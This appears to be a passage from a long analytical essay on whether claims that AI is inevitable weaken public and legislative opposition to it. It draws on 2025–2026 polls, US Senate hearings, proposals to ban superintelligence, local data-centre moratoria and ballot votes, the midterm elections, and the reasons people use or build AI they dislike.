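Landymore describes a large group of Americans as "quite fatalistic" because 17% told Politico they were almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity. Those people are very frightened, but they may also be convinced that a treaty would save everyone. In the newer Bryson Gillette survey, 61% said that humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI if somebody built it. That belief is about what would happen after it was built, and for many people it must be the main reason to prevent anyone from building it.

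Questions about everyday life measure whether people feel able to avoid AI, not whether they feel able to limit its development. In the King's College London poll, most British adults said AI would be hard to avoid, but the poll was about living with products that already exist. Someone who can't avoid the AI in their phone may still be able to vote for a limit on the next generation of models.

The most suggestive figure is that 64% of Americans said things in America are rigged for the elite, in Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (March 2026). People who believe that probably doubt that the government will restrain some of the richest companies in the world. But the belief can also motivate campaigners, who often win support by promising to end the rigging.

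Existing polls would be far more useful with two more questions. After asking people whether they would push the button, a pollster could ask whether the world's governments could stop AI if they tried, and what the person had done about AI in the past year. Inevitability claims might be holding back people who would push the button but think governments are powerless. If this group were 5% of the public, the claims could have little effect on public opinion. If it were 40%, and its members wrote far fewer letters than people who would push the button and think governments could stop AI, the claims would deserve much closer attention. Annenberg is well placed to ask these questions because it reinterviewed 93% of its spring respondents in the summer. Two or three rounds of answers could show whether people lose hope before or after they stop acting.

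### What people think other people want

Americans underestimate how many of their fellow citizens support climate policy, and they might make the same mistake about AI. But the polls described above asked people only for their own views, so there is no direct measure of any such mistake.

On most political subjects, people can guess a neighbour's opinion from the party sign in the front garden, but party is a weaker guide to opinions on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better or worse than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said she would have done about the same, compared with 7% and 6% on immigration. Ortutay and Sanders likewise report that few Americans think either party has an advantage on AI. Someone who wants AI restrained may therefore not know whether their neighbours agree.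 They hear a lot from company leaders and investors, and may assume those views are typical.

However, news outlets have reported many polls about AI since the summer, with headlines saying that most Americans want it slowed down. That coverage could have corrected the mistake, at least among people who follow politics.

The accuracy of people's guesses about public support for stopping AI depends on the poll question used for comparison. A guess that 45% of Americans want AI stopped would be close to the result of Politico's question about a pause, but 13 points below the result of Blue Rose's question about a button. A survey would therefore need to ask people to guess the result of a specific question, worded exactly as the pollster asks it. It would also help to survey AI company staff and legislators, since their mistakes could have larger effects than a voter's.

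People who know what the public wants may still not act on it. Teslo quotes an interview with Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic and expects AI to make nearly everyone permanently unemployable. Lin said that people should be angry with AI developers, then added, "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people." He already seems to have a fair idea of the opposition, so a poll would tell him little.

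### Agreeing that AI matters and putting it first

Large majorities say AI is important when pollsters ask about it directly. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. These questions are easy to say yes to because respondents don't have to rank AI against other issues.

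People give AI much less importance when they have to choose between it and other issues. Blue Rose Research has people repeatedly pick the most important issue from a list. In its March results, AI ranked 30th out of 40 issues, although its importance was rising faster than any other's.

The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Of these, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all respondents said extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

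Since 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without making AI a priority, only about 2% both expected extinction and prioritised AI. That is roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction. Another 4% of voters prioritised AI without expecting extinction, which is between 5% and 6% of the 73% who didn't expect it. Rounding makes both percentages rough, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have made hardly any difference to whether a voter prioritised it.

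Fatalism could explain this. A voter who thinks nothing can be done about AI has no reason to choose a candidate because of it, however frightening it is. But there are more ordinary explanations, and "don't care" is too harsh. The question allowed only two issues, so someone with a sick child may name health care and the cost of living and still worry a lot about AI. Candidates may also have offered no clear choice on AI. Jain suggests that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and points out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most widespread. If so, priorities could change quickly after a disaster or a wave of redundancies. To find out how much fatalism contributes, the pollster would have to ask that quarter of voters whether they think a government could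 lower the risk.

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports survey results showing that most Americans support strong measures against AI companies and are willing to vote against candidates over the issue. The institute opposes federal laws that would override state rules on AI, but it tried to word its questions neutrally, and several respondents complained that the survey was biased in the industry's favour. Their complaints suggest that they felt strongly about the issue. Still, it is easy to tell a pollster that AI would decide your vote when the question mentions no other issue. In an election, voters may have to weigh a candidate's support for regulating AI against positions they dislike, such as raising taxes.

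Donating and campaigning demand more of people than voting does, and polls provide even less information about them. Annenberg's two surveys included questions about regulation, data centres and jobs, but none about writing letters, giving money or protesting. In the petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues, only about one person signed for every fourteen who said they would. If a similar proportion of the 58% who would push a button to stop AI took some real step, that would still be millions of people, but a legislator might never hear from most of them.

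Americans did become more opposed to new data centres in their area during 2026. The share who opposed them rose from 49% in Annenberg's spring survey to 61% in the summer, and the share who strongly opposed them rose from 31% to 44%. Among the 1,241 people who took part both times, opposition rose by 12.5 points, far more than chance would explain. The share who expected AI to harm the country fell slightly, from 42% to 39%, so a growing dislike of AI in general can't be the reason.

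Opposition to data centres may have grown because people believe they can block them. A county board can refuse planning permission for a data centre, and residents can see whether it has, whereas nobody gets to vote on superintelligence. But people may also have become more worried about electricity bills, noise or water, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center did not ask for their reasons. If the belief that they can block a project matters, opposition should grow fastest near places where residents have already done so, even where bills have not gone up.

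## Legislators and organised opposition

The best place to look for evidence that inevitability claims have weakened resistance to AI is among people who could restrain the technology. In 2023 and 2024, a US Senate subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight, and some senators who wanted to regulate AI talked as if nobody could stop it. Over the next two years, however, opposition to AI grew quickly among voters, campaigners and politicians.

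### The Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach classified eight witnesses as working for technology companies and another five as having past or present ties to the industry. Leach also grouped passages of the testimony by theme. The main themes were that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead its development to protect American values.

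William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, made the plainest claim of inevitability. "The AI genie is already out of the bottle," he said, because researchers publish their algorithms and anyone can send software around the world. Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor, saying "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of experts' calls to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to rule out laws that would slow AI or meaningfully shape it. Leach adds that this belief makes a legislator's job easier, since there is no need to solve a problem that nobody can prevent.

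Booker did not get the genie metaphor from Dally, who spoke in September 2023, four months after Booker. People have used it about nuclear weapons for decades, so both men could have picked it up anywhere. The timing fits Leach's account better for claims about AI's benefits. In May, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the senators that his company hoped to build tools that would one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. In July, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without that qualification.

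Companies have also influenced how officials think before. Leach cites research by Waldman, who found that technology executives at more than fifteen Senate hearings between 2015 and 2020 described privacy as a matter of user choice and control. The Federal Trade Commission's guidance then often deferred to the industry's own practices. Senators could plausibly have absorbed the idea of inevitability from executives, but the hearings show only that both groups expressed it.

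Leach quotes representative passages but does not count them, so it is unclear how often anyone called AI inevitable. Some of the examples depend on interpretation. Altman contrasted giving society time to adjust with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once, but he never said that AI was inevitable. Leach points out that this contrast omits the option of not building the system. But a chief executive explaining his release strategy would probably omit that option whatever he thought governments could do.

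Blumenthal explained his doubt about a pause by comparing AI to a gold rush in which everyone was chasing the gold, there were no rules, and few law enforcers were around to prevent crimes. Senators can address a lack of rules, and about six weeks later he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a framework for a law that would require companies developing advanced models to get a licence from an independent oversight body. That body could slow AI down by refusing licences. Blumenthal clearly didn't think regulation was futile, even though he doubted that a pause would happen.

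Legislators can expect a pause to fail for different reasons. One may have found too few votes for it, another may think China would carry on, and a third may believe that the software has already spread too far. An election could change the first legislator's mind and a treaty could change the second's, but the third might never change theirs. In July 2023 all three could have said that a pause wasn't going to happen. Interviews could show which reason a legislator had, which is often unclear from transcripts.

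The other themes in the hearings could also have made senators go easy on AI companies. Leach notes that industry witnesses called AI inevitable but also treated it as so fragile that strict rules would hold it back. Christina Montgomery of IBM, for example, asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses so that Congress would not hinder innovation. That argument assumes Congress can affect the pace of innovation. A senator who accepted it would regulate lightly for fear that strict laws would slow innovation, rather than because such laws seemed futile.

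### How predictions narrow the choice of laws

Legislators who believe that advanced AI is coming might pass as many laws as they otherwise would but consider fewer kinds. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each of the three camps they studied narrows the options. People who fear extinction push for central control of AI development, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critics of AI's present harms regard reform as hopeless. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for instance, presents a choice between a global halt and extinction, which leaves little room for measures that would make AI somewhat safer. The Distributed AI Research Institute adds the option of refusing to build a harmful system even when it is technically possible, an option that predictions of progress tend to leave out.

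Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions in existing policy. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into risk categories in advance and imposes stricter duties on the riskier ones. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI applied extra requirements to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Oldenburg and Papyshev call both approaches deterministic because officials must assume they know beforehand where danger will come from. They would rather have officials monitor systems in use and reclassify them as harms appear.

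Calling a policy determinist because it relies on predictions stretches the word. A building code relies on predictions about which materials burn easily, but it doesn't imply that fires are inevitable. The AI Act also bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring. Still, both policies mostly govern how companies build and use AI, not whether they should build ever more capable systems. Officials who thought advanced AI was unstoppable would probably write rules like these, but so would officials who simply wanted the technology and hoped to make it safer.

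The same expectation can also support opposite policies. Biden's order set new requirements in response to more powerful AI. President Donald Trump revoked it and issued his own order on "removing barriers" to American leadership. Officials' goals seem to shape policy at least as much as their forecasts do.

### Calls to prohibit superintelligence

Two years after Blumenthal dismissed a pause, a large group of public figures called for a more drastic measure, a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It would last until scientists broadly agree that development will be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute organised the statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025, and Hardin (2026) gives the text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders,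 Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

The signatories included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures soon after the launch.

One of them came from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. At the Senate hearing in July 2023, he had valued AGI at a minimum of $14 quadrillion and called it "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". He had also signed that year's open letter asking for a six-month pause. Russell evidently thought the incentives to build AGI were enormous and kept campaigning anyway. But signing a statement takes very little effort, and as a famous scientist whose support can attract other people's, he has more reason than most to think his efforts matter.

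On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. A new cabinet-level agency would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

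The bill also tries to answer the argument that a rival would build superintelligence instead. It would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent anyone from developing it. Bernie Sanders's Senate office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their safeguards fell short. The companies could have made that promise sincerely only if they thought they could stop.

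According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. His bill has not become law, and Trump's opposition to slowing AI is a large obstacle. Years of inevitability claims did not keep the idea of a ban out of Congress, though it is unclear how many other members would have proposed one if they had thought it could work.

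### Campaigns against data centres

Opponents of data centres have won far more than opponents of superintelligence have. In June 2026 New York's legislature voted for a one-year pause on issuing certain permits for large data centres. The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

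Governor Kathy Hochul had previously wanted to leave the matter to local governments. On 14 July she issued a narrower pause by executive order, making New York the first state with a data centre moratorium. The pause lasts for up to a year while officials write new rules, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). It applies to data centres that draw at least 50 megawatts. SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the state will not issue discretionary environmental permits unless it has already deemed the application complete.

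Hochul said that data centres threatened to "hike up utility bills" and deplete natural resources, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction* (2026). NY Renews (2026), a coalition that welcomed the legislature's bill, complained about water use, air pollution, lost jobs and electricity bills. Most of these complaints would apply to any data centre, whether or not it was used for AI.

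New York's pause also does little to limit AI. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause* reports that the New York and New Jersey market had 657 megawatts of data centres in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia. Companies had applied to build 39 more large data centres in New York, but they can look for land in other states. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

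The campaigns spread anyway. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* that on 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided against the industry on 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that some Ohio towns banned only data centres using more than 25 megawatts, while others, including Granville and Urbana, banned all of them.

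In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 people where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, voters recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported the project. At least some opponents were willing to organise a recall, which takes far more effort than answering a poll.

*Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group that helped ten cities and villages restrict large data centres through their charters. All ten measures passed. Some communities were fighting a particular project, and others acted in advance after seeing what had happened to their neighbours. They may have learned from their neighbours that residents could win, or only what it was like to live near a data centre.

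### AI in the midterm elections

Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, as PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa blamed Governor Greg Abbott for the speed of construction and campaigned for a moratorium until the state passed new laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Abbott evidently also thought that the boom could be interrupted, since he had told the state's environmental regulator to halt data-centre permits six weeks before the election.

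AI's effect on the results is less clear. In an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more voters cited other factors, such as corruption and the cost of living. The poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so it did not separate voters worried about electricity bills from those worried about human extinction.

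*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats to win. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) is more cautious, arguing that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. The local measures are better evidence because each put data centres to a direct vote, whereas a vote for governor can also reflect the candidate's party and position on other issues, such as abortion.

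*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI campaign groups lost. These losses don't establish that voters were rejecting the industry, because Republicans did badly across the country and the industry's opponents spent more. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by groups that favour AI safety rules or take a populist line against the industry at $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million by groups aligned with the industry. Researchers could learn more by checking whether voters turned against incumbents more sharply in counties with a planned data centre than in similar counties without one.

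Some successful candidates wanted better terms from the industry rather than less of it. Abigail Spanberger won Virginia's 2025 election for governor after saying that data centres should "pay their fair share" for electricity, according to GZERO Media. Voters who wanted more data centres could also support that position.

### Whether hearing that there is no choice provokes people

Inevitability claims may have contributed to the backlash by making people resent their lack of choice, which would be a case of reactance. Kate Devlin, who leads the institute behind the King's College London survey, suggests something similar in her essay on AI doom. She writes that people hear they must "get on board or be left in the dust", and she thinks a feeling of powerlessness is feeding resentment of large technology companies.

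The survey gives this idea only weak support. It found that 52% of British adults saw more risks than benefits in AI in June 2026, up from 48% in October 2023. According to King's College London, people who limited their use of AI most often cited privacy, security and compliance (29%), followed by preferring their existing way of working (22%). Roar News, a student newspaper, reports that people commonly reject AI because it doesn't work as they would like or because they lack the skills to use it well, not as a direct political act. The university's summary differs on skills, but neither account suggests that most people who limit their use are protesting.

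Devlin may still be right about resentment, since people can be angry about AI without using it any less. Devlin and colleagues could test her explanation with their existing data. If powerlessness causes resentment, people who say they can't avoid AI should be angrier about it than equally frequent users who think they can. Even then, the cause might be the AI features on their phones rather than speeches about the future.

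Some academics are clearly reacting to inevitability claims. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining*, published in October 2025, collects examples of people and groups who defy these claims and sorts them into the four kinds in its title. *How to be ‘anti-AI’ in the 21st century* (2025) calls AI "seemingly inevitable, yet open to contestation" and sets out several ways to oppose it. But people who already disliked AI would also have reason to attack these claims. To show that the claims led anyone to join the opposition, researchers would need to find people who first became active after hearing them.

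Campaigners against data centres have plenty of reasons to be angry that don't depend on anyone calling AI inevitable. Matthew Rodriguez, who co-founded a community group in El Paso, for example, objects to how officials spend public money. He told Ruddock that rural Texans saw the same people closing their schools for lack of money and "giving billions to data centers".

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, worry that protests could make AI look more unstoppable. They point out that protesters' posters range from killer robots to figures on chatbots' water use, as if "AI" were a single thing. They argue that this helps companies present a collection of products as one autonomous force, too powerful for ordinary politics.

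That could be true of a march against killer robots. A vote against a data centre should have the opposite effect, because people who read about it learn that voters can stop a specific project. Luccioni and LaCroix mention temporary halts to construction in places including Hamilton, Ontario, and Thailand. Researchers could test this by showing people a news report about either a march or a successful local ban, then asking them whether governments could stop advanced AI.

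### What growing opposition can and cannot show

Opposition can grow even while inevitability claims hold it back. Suppose rising electricity bills would bring 100,000 new people into campaigns in a year, but inevitability claims persuade 30,000 of them not to join. The campaigns would still grow by 70,000, and newspapers would report a surge. Detecting the missing 30,000 would require a comparison with similar people who had not heard the claims.

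The claims also changed during 2026, as company leaders began to call for a slowdown. This could have increased opposition if earlier claims had been suppressing it, but the change came too late to explain much of the growth in opposition. New York acted in July, and Sanders and Casar announced their bill nine days before Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down.

A more basic problem is that most of the successful opposition was to data centres, and the reasons for thinking AGI is unstoppable mostly don't apply to a building.

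| | A local data centre | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse it | A council, a state or local voters | National governments, which would need to act together |
| Who would suffer from it | Mainly people nearby | Potentially everyone |
| How opponents know they have won | The developer fails to get permission | They can't be sure, because someone could still build it later |
| What happens if developers go elsewhere | Local opponents still get what they wanted | Opponents have failed |

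A resident of Piqua can be certain that somebody will build AGI and still hope to keep Meta's data centre out of town. So campaigns against data centres could have grown just as quickly even if inevitability claims had discouraged every opponent of AGI.

Suppose a company needs one more site to train its next model and considers ten towns, each with a 90% chance of refusing. Campaigners in any one town will probably succeed. But if the towns decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse is only about 35%, so the company will probably find a site. Someone who wants to stop the model may therefore reasonably think that joining a local campaign is a waste of time, even though residents who only want to keep the site out of their town have good reason to join.

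Local refusals affect AI development more when companies need many sites at once. Hashim reports that after the midterms, the bank Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data-centre capacity. Delays on that scale could slow the training of new models, even though most of the voters who caused them were probably thinking about water and electricity.

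A federal moratorium would go further than a state one because companies couldn't avoid it by moving to another state. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed one that would last until the country had strong safeguards. Sanders's Senate office says in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* that the bill is meant to slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up". The bill also covers electricity prices and damage to communities, so it could attract both people who fear advanced AI and people who only object to having a data centre next door.

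Fatalism about AGI might even lead people to join local campaigns. Someone who has given up hope of stopping the technology may settle for keeping data centres out of their own town. To test this, researchers could ask people in places where companies want to build data centres whether the world's governments could prevent AGI. They could then record who attends planning meetings and who writes to Congress about superintelligence. If people who think AGI is unstoppable attend as many meetings as their neighbours but write fewer letters, inevitability claims may be diverting opposition to AI instead of reducing it.

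## Reluctant use of AI and willingness to side with it

Americans are using AI more even as they come to like it less. They may have given up resisting because they expect AI to take over much of life whatever they do. The same resignation might lead engineers to build systems they consider dangerous, and might one day lead people to side with an AI system that is escaping human control. But using a chatbot, building one and taking its side against other people are very different acts, and people may have different reasons for each.

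### More use and less enthusiasm

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of them used chatbots and about a quarter did so every day. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) puts the share who used chatbots at 49%, up from 33% in 2024, and reports that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one. Pew changed its question between 2024 and 2026, but this is unlikely to have created the rise, because the old wording asked whether people had ever used a chatbot and so counted anyone who had tried one once.

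These totals don't show that anybody uses AI reluctantly. The users (49%) and the pessimists (40%) add up to less than 100%, so they could in theory be entirely different people. The two groups must overlap among adults under 30, however, because 66% used chatbots and 48% expected AI to harm society, so at least 14% did both. Roughly seven in ten adults of all ages thought AI would make their personal information less secure, so at least about a fifth of adults held that view and still used chatbots.

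Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) gives a better idea of how individuals behave, because it compares the feelings of daily AI users and people who never use it. Gallup surveyed more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29. The table gives the share who agreed that AI made them feel each emotion.

| Emotion | Everyone | Daily users | People who never use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 49% | 69% | 28% |
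| Excited | 22% | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 18% | 38% | 2% |
| Anxious | 42% | 28% | 60% |
| Angry | 31% | 18% | 59% |

Young people who dislike AI evidently tend to use it less. AI made 31% of the sample angry, and about 11% of the sample were angry and never used it (59% of the 19% who never used it). The other 20% or so must have used it at least now and then. Few of them were heavy users, since angry daily users made up only 4% of the sample.

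Either familiarity makes people like AI, or people who dislike it avoid it. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, since the share of daily users who felt excited fell by 18 points in a year, compared with 14 points for the whole age group.

Over the same year, anger across the age group rose by nine points, but the share using AI at least weekly stayed at about half. In a separate Gallup survey with Bentley University, 47% of adults aged 18 to 29 said AI did more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025 and 27% in 2024. In Laurin's studies of bans and an inauguration, people viewed a change more favourably once it had happened. Young Americans have had chatbots for several years and view them less favourably than before, so if they are rationalising AI at all, something else is outweighing the effect.

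### Why people use AI they dislike

The simplest explanation for reluctant use is that AI is useful. In the Pew survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% said they hurt it. Only half of adults use chatbots, so that 30% must be about six in ten users. Someone can find a chatbot useful and still think AI is bad for society. But usefulness doesn't easily explain the trend among young people. The share of Gallup's respondents who agreed that AI can help people finish work faster fell from 66% to 56% in a year, yet young people used AI about as much as before.

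Another reason people use AI reluctantly is that their employers require it. In the Pew survey, 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work, which includes both people who chose to and people who were told to. *Gen Z Is Turning Against AI in an Incredible Way* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Sharon Freystaetter, who left a technology job over ethical concerns. She said that everyone in her immediate circle avoided AI except her friends in computer science, who were "essentially mandated to use it".

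Managers who order staff to use a tool often also claim that it is inevitable. Paul Leonardi, who studies technology in organisations, examined such claims in *Indeterminacy and the discourse of inevitability in international technology management* (2008). He pointed out that managers often describe the changes a technology brings as bound to happen, even though the same technology can change two workplaces differently, depending on how people take it up. Describing the changes this way can hide the fact that somebody made a decision. Employees who are told "this is where the industry is going", rather than "we chose this software", may see little point in arguing.

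Leonardi's article is theoretical, so it doesn't show how much talk of inevitability changes what employees do. A company with many branches could test this by having managers at half of them introduce an AI tool as the company's choice, with a review after six months, while managers at the other half introduce the same tool as the unavoidable future. If staff at the second group of branches raised fewer objections, the talk of inevitability would be the likely cause, because everyone had the same tool and the same orders.

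Orders don't persuade everyone. Tangermann cites a survey by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, in which 44% of Gen Z workers said they were sabotaging their employer's AI strategy in at least one way. The survey's broad definition of sabotage included refusing to use AI tools, which is resistance, but also entering confidential company information into chatbots, which someone enthusiastic about AI might do out of carelessness.

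Fear of falling behind seems to matter most to students. Gallup found that 52% of school pupils thought they would need to know how to use AI if they continued their education after school, up from 47% a year earlier, and 48% thought they would need it in their careers. Eight in ten of Gallup's young respondents also thought AI tools were at least somewhat likely to make learning more difficult for them in the future.

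A student can consistently hold both views. If classmates use AI to write better applications, a student who refuses may lose a university place, even if the whole class would learn more without it. This is a belief about what other students will do, and a rule could change it. For example, if the university interviewed every applicant in person, the student would have much less reason to fear losing a place to classmates who use AI. Such a rule wouldn't change a belief that nobody can stop AGI.

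Nora Draper and Joseph Turow described a similar resignation about personal data in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (2019). They use "digital resignation" to describe how people feel when they want to control the information that companies hold about them but believe they can't. They argue that companies encourage this feeling, for example by writing privacy policies that hardly anyone can understand. Turow, Draper and Michael Hennessy counted 58% of adults as resigned in an American survey published in 2015. These people agreed that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and that they had come to accept having little.

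The people in the Pew survey who used chatbots despite expecting AI to weaken their privacy may feel the same way, or they may have decided that a quick answer about a rash is worth the risk. If a pollster reworded the two questions from 2015 for AI, they would help to separate people who are resigned, because they want a say in how AI develops but have come to accept having none, from people who are content because they don't much want a say.

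Many Americans don't act as though AI were unavoidable. Among the half of adults who didn't use chatbots, six in ten told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason. Roughly seven in ten non-users, or more than a third of all adults, said they were unlikely to start within a year, and only 5% of non-users thought it highly likely.

AI is harder to refuse when it appears by default. Six in ten adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so at least one adult in ten reads them without using a chatbot. Most of these people probably never decided to use AI and saw the summaries only because they ran an ordinary search.

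Pew also found that two-thirds of adults had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively. Many respondents seem to have been judging the people in office, so this probably isn't a sign of resignation. Between 2024 and 2026, the share without confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose by 20 points to 74% among Democrats. Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden in the meantime, which would have given people who thought that no government could control AI no reason to change their answer.

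Young people's distrust also began before the current claims about AGI. In *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI*, Stewart and Tanner (2026) see the backlash against AI as continuing a decade-long loss of trust in technology and social media companies among young people. Plenty of teenagers who distrust a social media company keep its app because their friends are on it, without needing to be persuaded that the app is inevitable.

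### Building what someone else would build anyway

An engineer who fears advanced AI can reason that refusing to build it would change nothing, because the company would hire someone else. For one engineer, this is nearly true. Suppose she turns down a job, the post stays empty for three months, and the person who then fills it does 90% as much work as she would have. Over three years, the company loses a little over six months of one engineer's time. On a team of 1,000 people, that delays the next model by about five hours.

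The argument doesn't hold for the engineers as a group. If half of the 1,000 left together, the company couldn't replace them within three months, especially as few people can do frontier research. Each engineer may be right that resigning alone would achieve nothing, but together they might still be able to stop the project. An engineer who accepts the argument therefore has a reason to organise colleagues before resigning, rather than carry on quietly.

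Some developers add that they would do the work more responsibly than whoever replaced them, as Altman did in 2015. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, badly needs work, and a laboratory that develops them offers him a job. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take it and make faster progress. Anyone who judges only by results should tell George to accept. Williams thought this reasoning ignores how much it matters that George himself would be doing work he finds abhorrent. If Williams was right, the moral objection to helping remains even when somebody else would have helped.

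Tao Lin, the Anthropic researcher who said he wouldn't meet the people his industry makes angry, also said that AI companies should slow their research to about a quarter of its current pace, because competition leaves too little time for safety testing. Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* (2026) summarises the November interview in which he said this, with the AI safety non-profit Palisade Research. Lin expected AI to equal or beat the best human experts in almost every field by about the end of 2027, and he put the chance that AI would eventually remove humanity from the equation at around 20%.

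Lin disapproves of the speed of the race but works for one of the companies in it, so in some sense he is accommodating it. But his advice makes sense only if companies can slow down, which a fatalist would deny. His job is to monitor requests to Anthropic's Claude models and block harmful ones, such as those about weapons. He could consider that worthwhile even if he wished nobody had built the models. Neither Free Press Journal nor *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become “Permanently Unemployable”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him defending his work by saying that others would do it anyway.

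Wilkins suspects a financial motive. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, the interview came out days before the company sold shares to the public, and frightening predictions can make a product sound powerful. The timing gives some reason for suspicion, but a demand to cut research by three-quarters is an odd way to attract investors. Money more convincingly explains why people with Lin's views stay than it explains the interview. Valuable shares raise the reward for going along, so they lower a person's accommodation threshold whether or not the person thinks AI is inevitable.

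In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), former employee Ivan Vendrov describes visiting the Anthropic office after his interviews and telling one of the founders that the government wouldn't do anything about AI until it was far too late. The founder disagreed and said that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted him. Vendrov writes that, looking back, this was when he decided to join.

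He had arrived with a fatalistic view of government, but a man who disagreed with that view and claimed to have influence won him over. Believing that they can affect outcomes can evidently lead people to build AI as well as to resist it. However, Vendrov was recalling the conversation more than three years later and gives only the gist of what people said.

Many AI researchers are in a similar position to Lin. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. Many people therefore work in a field they consider dangerous, but these figures don't show why they stay. Some may think their own research is harmless, and others that the benefits justify the risk.

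To test whether researchers stay in their jobs because they believe advanced AI is inevitable, a survey could ask them how long advanced AI would be delayed if they quit, if their company stopped, and if every company in their country stopped. A follow-up survey two years later could ask where they work. It would be fairly good evidence that the belief matters if those who had answered "no delay" to all three questions were much less likely to have left than others who were equally worried and held shares of similar value.

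### Successionism and the comfort it offers

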